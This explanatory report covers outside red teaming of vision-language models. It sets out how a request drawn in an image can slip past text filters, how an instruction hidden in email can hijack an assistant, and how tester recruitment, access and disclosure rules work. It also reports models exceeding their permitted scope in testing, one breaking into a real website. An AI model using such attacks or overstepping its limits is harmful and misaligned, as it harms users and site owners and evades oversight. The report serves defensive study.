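# Red teaming of vision-language models by outside experts, and how the attacks they find are fixed

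## How vision-language models read images, and what red teaming is

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to ask questions about scanned documents, to get descriptions of photographs they cannot see, or to have software operate a computer from pictures of its screen. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, to find its weaknesses before others do. AI developers red team their models with their own staff, and some also bring in outside testers, meaning people or organisations they do not employ. Image input gives these testers more ways to attack a model, because the way it processes pictures can let a request or instruction in an image get past safeguards that developers built for text.

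### How an image reaches the language model

A vision-language model uses a language model to write its answers, and the language model works on numbers. Software called a tokenizer splits typed text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Images must also be converted into vectors before the language model can process them.

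A typical vision-language model first cuts the image into small squares called patches, as *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 294-by-196-pixel image cut into 14-by-14-pixel patches, which makes 21 patches across and 14 down, or 294 in all. A neural network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a vector. It also mixes information between patches, so that each vector reflects the whole image as well as its own patch, as the introductory text *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains.

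A small network called the connector then converts these vectors to the length that the language model uses. The converted vectors are called visual tokens, and there are often far fewer of them than patches. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one visual token. Google's Gemma 3 compresses more, cutting an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averaging them down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token then covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, which can hold several letters of ordinary print.

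Last, the model lines up the visual tokens with the text tokens. If the image yields the vectors $v_1,\dots,v_{N_V}$ and the typed text yields $t_1,\dots,t_{N_T}$, the language model receives

$$H^0 = (v_1,\dots,v_{N_V},\,t_1,\dots,t_{N_T}),$$

a single sequence of $N_V + N_T$ vectors, all of the same length. From here on it does what it would do with text alone and predicts the next token, over and over. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) treats the whole task as ordinary language modelling on a stream in which some tokens happen to come from images. The model writes only text tokens.

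Designs differ. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) notes that Qwen3.5, the successor to Qwen3-VL, learned from mixed text, images and video from the start, whereas older models added vision to a finished text model. In both, the language model still processes picture and text together. All of these models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their learned numbers, and their developers publish the architecture. Developers of closed models often do not, so for those models the account above is inferred from published designs and the models' behavior.

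### Why words in a picture act like typed words

Developers train vision-language models to read text in images. Qwen Team included optical character recognition (OCR) data, which pairs images of text with the text itself, in the first stage of Qwen3-VL's training. The team collected 30 million of these samples in-house and synthesised about 30 million more to cover 29 further languages. Models that can read ordinary text in a photograph, such as a receipt, can also read instructions that appear in one.

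Researchers disagree about how much vision-language models use the same components to read images as they do to read typed text. Both sides study attention heads, small components inside the language model that select which earlier tokens feed into the next word. Some heads specialise in copying words from earlier text. Baek and colleagues looked for heads that copy words from images and found a largely separate group. Heads common to both groups made up a share of 0.35 of all heads in either group in one model and 0.13 in another. Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, had models transcribe whole passages, tables and formulas. In a small Qwen model, they found that between 13 and 17 of the 20 strongest reading heads were also among the 20 strongest text-copying heads, an overlap of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 on Baek and colleagues' measure.

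The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so both sets of numbers can be right. Experiments that switch heads off give better evidence. When Huangfu and colleagues disabled the 20 strongest text-copying heads, the error in transcribing running text from images rose from 0.11 to 0.62, where 0 is perfect. Disabling the reading heads also damaged the retrieval of typed text, though in a newer Qwen model they had to remove 27 heads before it suffered. Baek and colleagues found some sharing too. Switching off text-copying heads clearly hurt answers about scanned documents in one of their two models, but not the other. Overall, models seem to reuse some of the same heads for typed text and text in images, to a degree that varies by model.

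Processing images and text in a shared sequence does not guarantee that what a model learns on one kind of input carries over to the other. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, gave models a shape-counting puzzle either as a picture or as typed coordinates. Models with vision training did far better on the picture than on the coordinates, where they did no better than the text-only models they were built from. The experiment concerns geometry and tests transfer from vision to text, so it is only indirect evidence about safety. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model that refuses a typed request will refuse the same request in a photograph. Microsoft's red team found a model that usually refused typed requests but often complied when the same requests were in images.

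A filter in front of the model can check the user's typed text by searching for suspicious phrases or passing the text to a classifier. If the user writes a forbidden request in an image and types only a harmless remark, the filter has nothing to catch. The image file stores the words as colour values rather than characters, but the model can still read them. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), its published report on the safety tests and safeguards for its first widely available model with image input, called it infeasible to search for such attacks with text-based heuristics. A developer can run OCR software on the image to give the filter text to check, or train the model itself to refuse forbidden requests it reads in images.

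### The model and the system around it

Those two remedies act in different places. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines AI models as algorithms and statistical models trained on data to make predictions or decisions. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as data inputs, software and interfaces. In a chat product that accepts images, the system includes the upload function, any input filter, any moderation classifier (a separate model that scores content for material the developer disallows), account monitoring for abuse, and the rules on what the product may be used for.

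Every fix is either model-level or system-level. A model-level fix changes the model's behaviour through further training, so it applies wherever the model is used. A system-level fix, such as a filter or a product limit, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It protects only the products that include it, so it doesn't apply when someone downloads the model or runs it through another product. OpenAI used both kinds for GPT-4V.

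The meaning of a test result also depends on this distinction. *What is Red Teaming?*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how Microsoft prepared Bing Chat, its first product built on OpenAI's GPT-4. More than 20 Microsoft specialists first probed the model without any Microsoft safeguards, to find as many kinds of failure as they could. Later, more than 50 tested the product in weekly rounds with its safeguards in place. They started from the first group's list of risks and still found new ones.

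*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on the work of Microsoft's in-house red team. It warns that an attack that works on a bare model may fail against the finished product, and that testers who look only at the model will miss weaknesses in the software around it. The team examined one application that used AI to process video and found an outdated media component that a malicious video file could exploit to reach the service's internal resources. Retraining the model would not have helped; the developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. A red-team finding is therefore hard to interpret without the model version and a list of the safeguards that were switched on.

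### Red teaming and benchmarking

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a fixed way of scoring the outputs. Anyone who has it can rerun it and use it to compare two models or two checkpoints (versions of one model saved at different stages of training). A red teamer instead tries an input, looks at the answer, and uses it to decide what to try next.

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that benchmarks can measure only harms that somebody has already defined, and a new capability may bring others. Ahmad and colleagues consider outside testers particularly valuable in such cases, where no reliable benchmark exists and developers lack the experience to know what a good one would measure. They give the example of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Red teamers testing its speech found cases where it unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice.

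This freedom makes red teaming a less precise measure of how often a model fails. Model outputs vary from one run to the next, so a single harmful answer shows that a failure can happen but not how often it does. Counts of findings don't measure this well either, because they depend on how many testers there were, how skilled they were and how long they had. The GPT-4V card includes both red teaming findings and results from fixed evaluations, and readers should distinguish between them. In a fixed internal evaluation, the model refused to identify people in photographs more than 98% of the time. Red teamers found that it refused questions about hate symbols in some instances but not all, and the card gives no rate for these refusals.

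Automation narrows the gap in scale but doesn't close it. The Frontier Model Forum describes a Google DeepMind project in which one language model wrote about 500,000 test questions that drew offensive replies from another, a chatbot version of a model named Gopher. This is still a search for failures. The questions become a benchmark only once someone picks a fixed set of them and an agreed way to score the answers.

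### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Two kinds of attack recur throughout this work, and they differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get the model to give help it is meant to refuse. For example, the user might upload an image with a forbidden request drawn in it.

In a prompt injection, a third party targets the user by planting an instruction in content that the model will read while working for that user. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends the user a message with a hidden instruction that tells the assistant to output a malicious link. The user may click on it and lose data or install malware. The attack works because language models have difficulty telling instructions from the data they are supposed to work on. Images add places to hide such instructions. A visual token in the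 sequence $H^0$ carries information about what is in the picture and where, but it doesn't indicate who put any words there or whether the user wanted the model to obey them.

The same picture can be used for a jailbreak or an injection, depending on who supplies it. The model should decline the request in a jailbreak, but in an injection it should ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task. The planted instruction may ask for something that would be allowed if the user had typed it, such as forwarding the user's own document.

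Published reports use these terms inconsistently. Bullwinkel and colleagues classify a user's own image attack as "LLM Prompt Injection" and call the email attack a "cross-prompt injection attack". Comparing results from different teams therefore requires first checking who the attacker was in each test.

### From DALL-E 2 to GPT-4V

OpenAI says it began using outside red teamers for major launches in 2022, with DALL-E 2, which generates images from text, the reverse of what a vision-language model does. That February, before the release, the company invited 23 external researchers to look for flaws, as Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reported. One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI did so, starting with about 400 people. Testers also found that "visual synonyms" got past the defences against sexually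 explicit images, and according to Ahmad and colleagues the company strengthened those defences before deployment.

For GPT-4, which came next, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022. The Frontier Model Forum puts their number at 41, from fields that included chemistry, cybersecurity, law and education. They had access to early versions of the model and later to versions with safeguards under development, and OpenAI repeated the testing as it added more safeguards.

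The GPT-4V card of September 2023 extends this work to image input and covers both early users and expert testers. Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for people with impaired vision, began a pilot in March 2023 with nearly 200 blind and low-vision users, and more than a thousand others tried the model in a developer trial. The outside experts focused on the risks that came with vision. OpenAI grouped their most useful feedback under six headings, among them medical advice, disinformation and "visual vulnerabilities", and then described fixes to both the model and the system. For GPT-4o, the company worked with more than 100 outside testers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, experts began red teaming on early checkpoints, and the company then turned the risks they found into structured measurements before developing mitigations.

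The steps of red teaming have stayed much the same. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a developer first decides which questions are open, which testers can answer them, and which versions of the model or system to let them use. The developer then provides an interface, instructions and a format for recording findings. Staff compare the testers' reports with existing policy, decide which describe real failures, and build repeatable tests from them. The developer then fixes the system or the model, and testers attack it again. Microsoft ran several rounds of red teaming and repair on its Phi-3 language models because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues caution, a mitigation can introduce new risks.

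## Who the outside testers are and how they are recruited

A developer first has to decide what it needs outside testers for. Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for OpenAI's outside red teaming. The first two are to discover risks that nobody has listed yet and to find attacks that get past existing safeguards. The third is to bring in knowledge that the company's own staff may lack, such as regional politics, law or medicine. For OpenAI's o1 models, for instance, scientists assessed how well the models could develop protocols for biology experiments. The fourth is independent assessment, which can make the results more credible by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest.

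Few people can serve all four purposes. Someone skilled at breaking safeguards may not notice that a model has misread a medical scan, and a radiologist may never have tried to jailbreak a model. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent more than 150 hours over six months working with biosecurity experts to learn whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the company also showed the experts how to jailbreak its models. Developers can also combine testers with different strengths.

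### Specialists recruited by open call

At first, OpenAI recruited outside experts for one release at a time. In 2023 it set up the Red Teaming Network, a standing group of specialists it could call on at any stage of a model's development. In its public invitation to join, OpenAI (2023) listed fields including chemistry, law, healthcare, child safety, biometrics and steganography (hiding messages inside other data, such as images).

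OpenAI wanted people with expertise in a relevant field, a commitment to AI safety and no conflicts of interest. It also looked for members of under-represented groups, people from many countries and speakers of more than one language. It did not require technical ability or experience with AI. Members could contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI paid them for the projects they joined, though the call for applications gave no rates. They worked under non-disclosure agreements, and their work could stay confidential indefinitely, but they remained free to publish other research. Applications closed on 1 December 2023. The network was still running in 2026, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (2026).

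An open call can reach specialists whom nobody at the company knows and who would never apply for a job in AI, but it gets little of their time. In five hours, a doctor can upload some images and note the answers that look dangerous. Finding out which changes to the image or the question make the failure appear or disappear takes much longer. A network recruited this way is therefore better at discovering problems than at testing how well a safeguard withstands attacks.

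### Security firms and government institutes

Security firms have full-time staff and their own test environments, so they can run longer and more technical tests. Irregular, which works with OpenAI, has models search for hidden information by exploiting weaknesses in a simulated environment. In July 2026 it told OpenAI that one of these environments, which it had meant to isolate, was connected to the public internet. OpenAI (2026) reported that the fictional target in one test had the same name as a real domain, and that the model broke into the real website. Irregular paused the evaluations and added safeguards. A developer that hires a security firm needs to check how well the firm contains its tests as well as how well it attacks.

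Governments fund institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so these testers do not depend on developers for income and can put in more effort than a volunteer with a few hours to spare. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how UK AISI's red teamers found a universal jailbreak (a single attack pattern that works across many requests) for GPT-5.5. They built software that kept the pattern in place through long exchanges. OpenAI credits CAISI with chaining several exploits, using methods from cybersecurity and machine learning.

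Institutes still need developers to give them early access, and in the GPT-5.5 test OpenAI supplied the harmful requests. The examples OpenAI describes concern cyberattacks and biological misuse, so a developer worried about misread scans or hate symbols would have to find other testers. Institutes have also had trouble containing models. In July 2026 UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access during a cyber test, and it later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another developer's models.

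### Academic groups and uninvited researchers

University groups often study one class of attack in depth and publish their methods so that others can check them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists weaknesses that outside researchers found after models were on the market, including safety failures in less widely used languages and ways to remove a model's safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Such studies need a model that stays the same between experiments, but companies often change or withdraw the versions they offer. Some academics work with developers by invitation. Safety and security researchers could also apply to try OpenAI's next models before release through a separate call, *Early access for safety testing*.

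Other researchers test a released product without asking the developer. They choose their own questions, see what ordinary users see, and need nobody's approval to publish. But if the product is closed, they see only the final result. Longpre and colleagues point out that when an image is rejected, these researchers cannot easily tell whether a filter caught the input, the model declined to answer, or the interface cut off the reply. They can therefore show that an attack works on the product, but often can't tell the developer which safeguard failed.

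These researchers also risk losing access to the product. The companies' terms of service generally prohibit jailbreaks and other attempts to get around safeguards, whatever the motive. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether images from its generator copied existing work.

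The authors also report that fear of such reprisals can push researchers towards safer subjects, such as text instead of more provocative visual outputs. If so, uninvited research will tend to miss problems with images. Their evidence comes from informal discussions with each other and with colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out people who were too worried to start such research. It shows that the deterrent exists, but not how many studies it has stopped.

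### Contests and bounties

Prize contests and bug bounties (standing offers to pay for reports of flaws) reward testers for successful attacks instead of for their time. They can attract far more people than a developer could interview, and those people can bring a wide range of tricks. What they look for depends largely on the rules.

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, offering rewards for prompt injections that hijack an AI agent at least half the time. The program excluded jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for particular harms such as biological risks. A tester could therefore earn a reward for hiding an instruction in a web page that makes another person's agent leak private data, but not for drawing a forbidden request in a picture to get a rude or easily searchable answer.

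Under the 50% rule, staff do not have to investigate reports they cannot reproduce, but testers have little reason to report rarer failures. An attack that works one time in ten can still be serious if the attacker can easily repeat it.

### Matching the testers to the risk

Ahmad and colleagues recommend that developers model the threats before they choose testers. For each area, developers should ask: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The answers depend on the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility of the model acting autonomously or seeking power. For its image generator DALL-E 3, misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people mattered more, so the company needed testers with different experience. Age, gender, education, location and language, as well as profession, affect what a tester will notice. OpenAI's testers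 for GPT-4o spoke 45 languages between them and came from 29 countries, according to the company's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

Adding image input to GPT-4 changed the mix of experts needed to test it. In the GPT-4V system card, OpenAI judged that images did not meaningfully increase the model's ability to help with weapons or to replicate itself. It carried over GPT-4's assessment of those risks and focused the new testing on how the model read scientific diagrams and medical images, what it assumed about people in photographs, and how it handled hate symbols and disinformation. This work called for scientists, clinicians and people who know how extremist groups use imagery.

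The GPT-4V card thanks 25 expert testers by name. It describes those who tested medical advice as medically trained, and says they considered the needs of both patients and professionals. It doesn't give the testers' individual fields, employers or hours, or match names to risk areas, so a reader cannot tell whether the people who tested hate symbols knew those used outside the United States, or whether one clinician or several looked at the scans. The Frontier Model Forum gives more detail for GPT-4, listing the expert testers' main fields and explaining that OpenAI chose them for their earlier research or experience in the risk areas. Ahmad and colleagues include testers' backgrounds and focus areas among the details that a developer might disclose, and these would help anyone judging such an exercise.

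The card reports separately on the early users. OpenAI analysed a sample of the developer trial's traffic from July and August 2023 and found that 20% of the sampled prompts asked for general explanations or descriptions of an image. Such traffic helps a developer estimate how often risky requests will come up, which a small group of experts cannot do.

Blind and low-vision users of Be My Eyes drew attention to a drawback of having the model refuse to describe faces. Many wanted to know what the people they met looked like, as sighted people can. OpenAI was concerned about privacy and bias, and began designing a way to describe faces without naming anyone. Like the thousand-odd people in the developer trial, these users had ordinary needs and weren't trying to attack the model. Counting both groups as red teamers would make the expert exercise look at least forty times larger than it was.

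### What outside testing costs

Outside red teaming takes a lot of staff time and money, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that smaller organisations may be unable to do it at scale. They recommend turning testers' findings into repeatable tests to get more value from the work. The results also go out of date quickly because developers keep changing a product after release.

Testers have to think like attackers and spend time with harmful material, which can cause psychological distress, especially for people from marginalised groups. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Before agreeing to test image input, testers should know what kinds of pictures they may have to look at.

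Testers may also learn of a new jailbreak before the developer has a fix, and if it leaks, many more people can use it. Access to an unreleased model can also give testers an advantage over competitors in research or business, a problem that Ahmad and colleagues call "picking early winners". The network prefers people without conflicts of interest, but those who know most about AI in a field often do research or run businesses that depend on it, so they stand to gain from early access.

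Suitable testers become harder to find as models improve, because judging expert-level answers requires an expert and breaking stronger safeguards takes more skill and patience. Developers can automate some of the search for attacks, but they still need someone who can tell whether the output is dangerous.

### How independent the testers are

OpenAI's claim that outsiders provide independence is harder to defend than its other reasons for using them. The developer usually chooses the testers, pays them and limits what they can publish.

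The developer also sets the initial agenda. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains that internal teams set the first priorities and that outside testers later refine or expand them. OpenAI also decides which members of the network to invite to each project, although it promised to emphasise new perspectives in later ones. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that contacts at OpenAI help people get into its access programmes. Some applicants without such contacts never hear back, though a backlog of applications may explain part of this, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, a developer that makes these decisions in private can leave out its critics without outsiders knowing.

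OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that payment to outside assessors never depends on their results, and that some assessors decline payment. This policy rules out paying assessors more for favorable findings, but a firm that hopes for another contract still has a reason to stay on good terms with its client.

The most important restrictions on outside testers are the limits on what they can publish. In 2025 OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with organisations that assess its models before release. The assessors may use their findings in non-commercial research, but only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. OpenAI's confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and whatever the assessors discover by using them. Outside testers often work on early checkpoints, and if OpenAI never releases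 a checkpoint, findings about it can stay confidential. Under one of the excerpts, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

OpenAI argues that these agreements let it share non-public information that assessors need, and that its review protects intellectual property and catches factual errors. Ahmad and colleagues add that publishing an attack could help people misuse the model. These are good reasons to withhold the details of a working jailbreak until there is a fix, but weaker reasons to withhold a failure rate or a tester's overall judgement, which would help an attacker little.

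Outside testers can still publish with OpenAI's approval. METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that evaluate AI models, have published reports on OpenAI models after OpenAI reviewed the drafts, and so has Irregular. But readers cannot tell what OpenAI asked them to remove, or whether other reports went unpublished. Confidential testing can still uncover new risks, break safeguards and supply expertise, but the public has less reason to trust the results when the company being tested has approved what is published.

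### Safe harbours and legal duties

One remedy is to protect researchers whom the developer has not chosen. Longpre and colleagues propose that companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith. Under the legal part, a company would commit not to sue these researchers under American computer-misuse and copyright laws. Under the technical part, it would protect their accounts from suspension and let them appeal mistakes. In return, researchers would avoid harming users, respect privacy and keep any flaw they find confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

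Malicious users could pose as researchers to gain this protection. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would depend on how people behaved, so anyone who broke the rules would lose it. They also suggest that universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse through their accounts. This would take some of the choice away from the developer, though a company could still refuse to work with critical organisations. Longpre and colleagues insist that companies should not have sole discretion over what counts as good faith, which Meta's and Anthropic's policies gave them at the time. A company's promise would not prevent criminal charges, and in some places knowingly generating certain content is a crime, even for a test. That affects image generators more than models that answer in text.

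After seeing an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although the researchers still found its scope somewhat unclear. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, announced a common safe harbour for AI research on 20 January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to support them if someone else does. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's legal chief told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

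HackerOne's framework is voluntary, and according to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but wants to coordinate the timing. It also asks them to do only what is needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. That rule suits software bugs, which one demonstration can prove, but it could discourage researchers from measuring how often a model obeys a request in an image, because that takes many attempts.

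Outside testers also lack a consistent way to report what they find. Longpre and colleagues found that disclosure procedures, and even the chance of getting a reply, varied greatly between companies. A researcher whose attack works on several models may have to report it to each developer separately. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Anthropic was setting up a process for developers and others to share information about national security risks and ways to reduce them, but this would not cover most of the failures that GPT-4V's testers found.

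The European Union has gone further, with a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could start enforcing them a year later.

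The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to the code to have qualified outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk before they put it on the market. A signatory is exempt if its model is at least as safe as an earlier one, or if it searched early for evaluators and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must take the added uncertainty into account. A developer that uses outside evaluators must explain its choice of evaluator to the EU's AI Office.

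After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. Unless the circumstances are exceptional, they cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after they learn of the findings. This gives evaluators a much stronger right to publish than OpenAI's contract excerpts do, but the limit appears in the rules on testing after release. Evaluators who need commercially confidential information before release must agree to protect it, and the code sets no similar deadline for them.

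The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. A model that misreads a scan or fails to recognise a hate symbol would not automatically require an outside evaluation.

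In August 2026, after the incidents at Irregular and UK AISI, OpenAI announced a review of how it arranges outside testing. The review will cover how the company handles requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and how testers isolate and monitor their work. Stricter terms could make these tests safer, but they could also exclude academics and small organisations that cannot afford the necessary security. The tests in both incidents used models with few safeguards, and signatories to the EU code are asked to give outsiders the same kind of access.

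## Giving testers access, instructions and a form for their findings

After choosing its testers, a developer has to decide which version of the model they will attack, what software they will use to reach it and what to tell them. It also needs a standard way for testers to record their findings, so that its staff can reproduce each failure and check whether they have fixed it.

### Which version to test

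Ahmad and colleagues compare four levels of access. The earliest is a checkpoint with no safeguards. Testing it shows what the model can do before post-training, the stage in which it learns to follow instructions and to refuse, and the developer can still use the results in that stage. But such a checkpoint is harder to use than a finished model and often less helpful, so testers may underestimate what the released version can do. The developer may also have to prepare the checkpoint specially.

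At the next level, the model has been trained to refuse some requests, but the system around it is unfinished. Testers can look for requests that get past the refusals. A later version adds system-level safeguards such as filters, though it may still lack the monitoring and enforcement of the live service. Only the released product has all of these protections, but its users are already exposed to any failure the testers find.

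When the near-final system blocks a forbidden request drawn in an image, either a filter or the model itself may have stopped it. The developer should keep a version available with the filter switched off, so that testers can repeat the request and see whether the model refuses on its own.

Findings from any version of a model can go out of date. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o's speech, an early version refused to identify a speaker by voice in 83% of the cases where it should have refused. The released version did so in 98%, so most of the failures a tester could have found in the early version were gone by release. An attack that fails on an early version may also work on a later one, because further training can give the model new abilities. A developer should therefore rerun the attacks behind serious findings on the version it intends to release, along with some of the attacks that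 failed.

### How OpenAI staged two campaigns

OpenAI's outside testers worked on GPT-4o in four phases from early March to late June 2024. In the first, 10 testers used early checkpoints that handled only speech and text, one exchange at a time. In the second, 30 testers used checkpoints that also accepted images, had early safeguards and allowed longer conversations. In the third, 65 testers tried improved safeguards on checkpoints that could also produce images. Testers used an internal tool for these three phases. In the fourth, 65 testers used voice mode in the iPhone app to speak to final release candidates and show them video. The four groups add up to 170, but OpenAI gives the total only as more than 100 testers, so some people may have taken part in more than one phase.

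The campaign tested images less thoroughly than a reader might assume from these numbers. The checkpoints that accepted images already had some safeguards, so outside testers did not see how the model handled pictures without them. The inputs listed for the fourth phase are audio and video, which leaves out the ordinary case of a user uploading a picture to the finished app and typing a question about it. OpenAI had asked the testers to concentrate on safeguards for speech, the main new feature of GPT-4o. It reported no risks from text or vision beyond those it had already described for GPT-4 and GPT-4V. The figure of "more than 100 testers" covers the whole campaign, most of which concerned speech.

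OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes the testing of Operator, an AI agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf, working from pictures of the screen. Staff from the safety, security and product teams tested it first, without safeguards in either the model or the product, and had instructions to step in before it caused real harm. OpenAI gave access to outside testers in twenty countries only after adding a first set of safeguards, and asked them to get around those safeguards, including with jailbreaks and prompt injections.

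Testing without safeguards also gives a developer a baseline for measuring how much the safeguards help. In a separate test, OpenAI gave the unprotected model 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The model made 13 errors, five of which were possibly severe or hard to reverse, including an email to the wrong person. OpenAI estimates that having the agent ask for confirmation before important steps cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

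Operator had access to the live internet, so OpenAI advised the outside testers not to ask for anything that could cause real harm. OpenAI acknowledges that this limit may have kept them from finding the worst cases. Some testers built mock websites, databases or emails and used them to attack the agent. Mock sites need checking, because in Irregular's test an agent attacked a real site by mistake.

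Keeping outsiders away from the unprotected agent made accidents less likely, but it meant that only the company's own staff had seen how that version behaved. A model that only answers questions about pictures poses less danger, so its developer has less reason to keep outside testers away from early checkpoints.

### How testers reach the model

Testers can use the consumer product, connect their own software through a programming interface (API), or work in a tool built for red teaming. Testing in the product comes closest to what users experience. The product may shrink or compress a picture before the model receives it, and its filters may block the picture, so only a test in the product shows whether an attack still works after these steps. The product also suits testers who don't write code, such as some doctors and lawyers.

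With an API, a tester can send hundreds of versions of an image and count how many produce the failure. This is the practical way to learn whether the failure depends on, for example, the size or language of the text in the image. But the API may lack some of the app's safeguards or have different ones, so a failure rate measured through the API may not apply to the app.

Ahmad and colleagues describe red-teaming tools that can show several answers to the same prompt side by side, so that a tester can see whether a harmful answer is typical or rare. A chat window encourages testers to explore, while a screen that leads them through set tasks produces more uniform data. In the last phase of GPT-4o testing, OpenAI had testers talk to the model in the app and then review and label the conversations in the internal tool.

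Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, used a tool that sent each prompt to four models at once. Their 26 testers wrote 363 prompts with images and a text-only version of each. Raters did not know which model had written an answer or whether the prompt had included an image. With one attempt per prompt, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 8% of the time with an image and 30% of the time as text alone. Attacks on Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus succeeded more often with an image (45%) than as text alone (32%).

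Newer models have since replaced all four, so these rates are out of date, but the pairing is worth copying because without the text version, a developer cannot tell whether the picture made any difference. The two versions have to match closely, though. In one pair, the user asked for a singer's home address, identifying the singer by name in the text version and by photograph in the other. A model might refuse the photograph version only because it had learned not to identify people from photographs. The tool also allowed only one message per conversation, so the testers could not look for failures that develop over several messages.

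### What to tell the testers

According to Ahmad and colleagues, instructions might describe the model and its known limits, the safeguards in place, the interface, the risks that matter most and the format for results. OpenAI often leaves the instructions open-ended when it is looking for unknown risks. When it knows what it wants to test, it may specify the subject, the imagined attacker and the way to present findings. Testers working with images also need to know which file types the system accepts, whether it can still see pictures from earlier in a conversation, and what they must not upload.

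The wording of instructions has received little study. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 by software. It identifies thirteen ways the instructions differed.

| What differs | Range in the earlier work |
|---|---|
| Subject | Any harm at all, or one field such as medicine |
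| Length | One line to several hundred words |
| Examples | None, suggested topics, or complete attacks |
| Definition of harm | None, or a list of categories with criteria |
| Expertise | No requirement, or a professional licence |
| Target and access | A chat window, or an API to a working agent |
| Conduct | Strict limits, or an order to ignore ethics |
| Role | Attacking only, or separate attackers, judges and reporters |
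| Scoring | A yes-or-no label afterwards, or a score during the attack |
| Report format | Free text, or a fixed template |
| Time and budget | 30 minutes to two weeks, or a set number of queries |
| Timing | Everyone together, or each tester separately |
| Incentives | Fixed pay, prizes, or an appeal to AI safety |

Human testers often get rules about what they must not do, while an attacking model is often told that no ethical limits apply, since it might otherwise refuse the work.

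Feffer and colleagues then ran a simulation to measure how much the instructions matter. The attackers were AI models, and their attacks used only text. The experiment can therefore suggest what to try with people who test models with images, but it cannot show how they would respond.

The researchers started from five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI had used with human testers. A model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the general category, the next named loss of life, and the narrowest also named a particular poison.

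For each set, the model GLM-4.7-Flash wrote 100 attacks and revised them in response to the target's answers. With five open-weight models as targets, this produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted 6 or more as a success.

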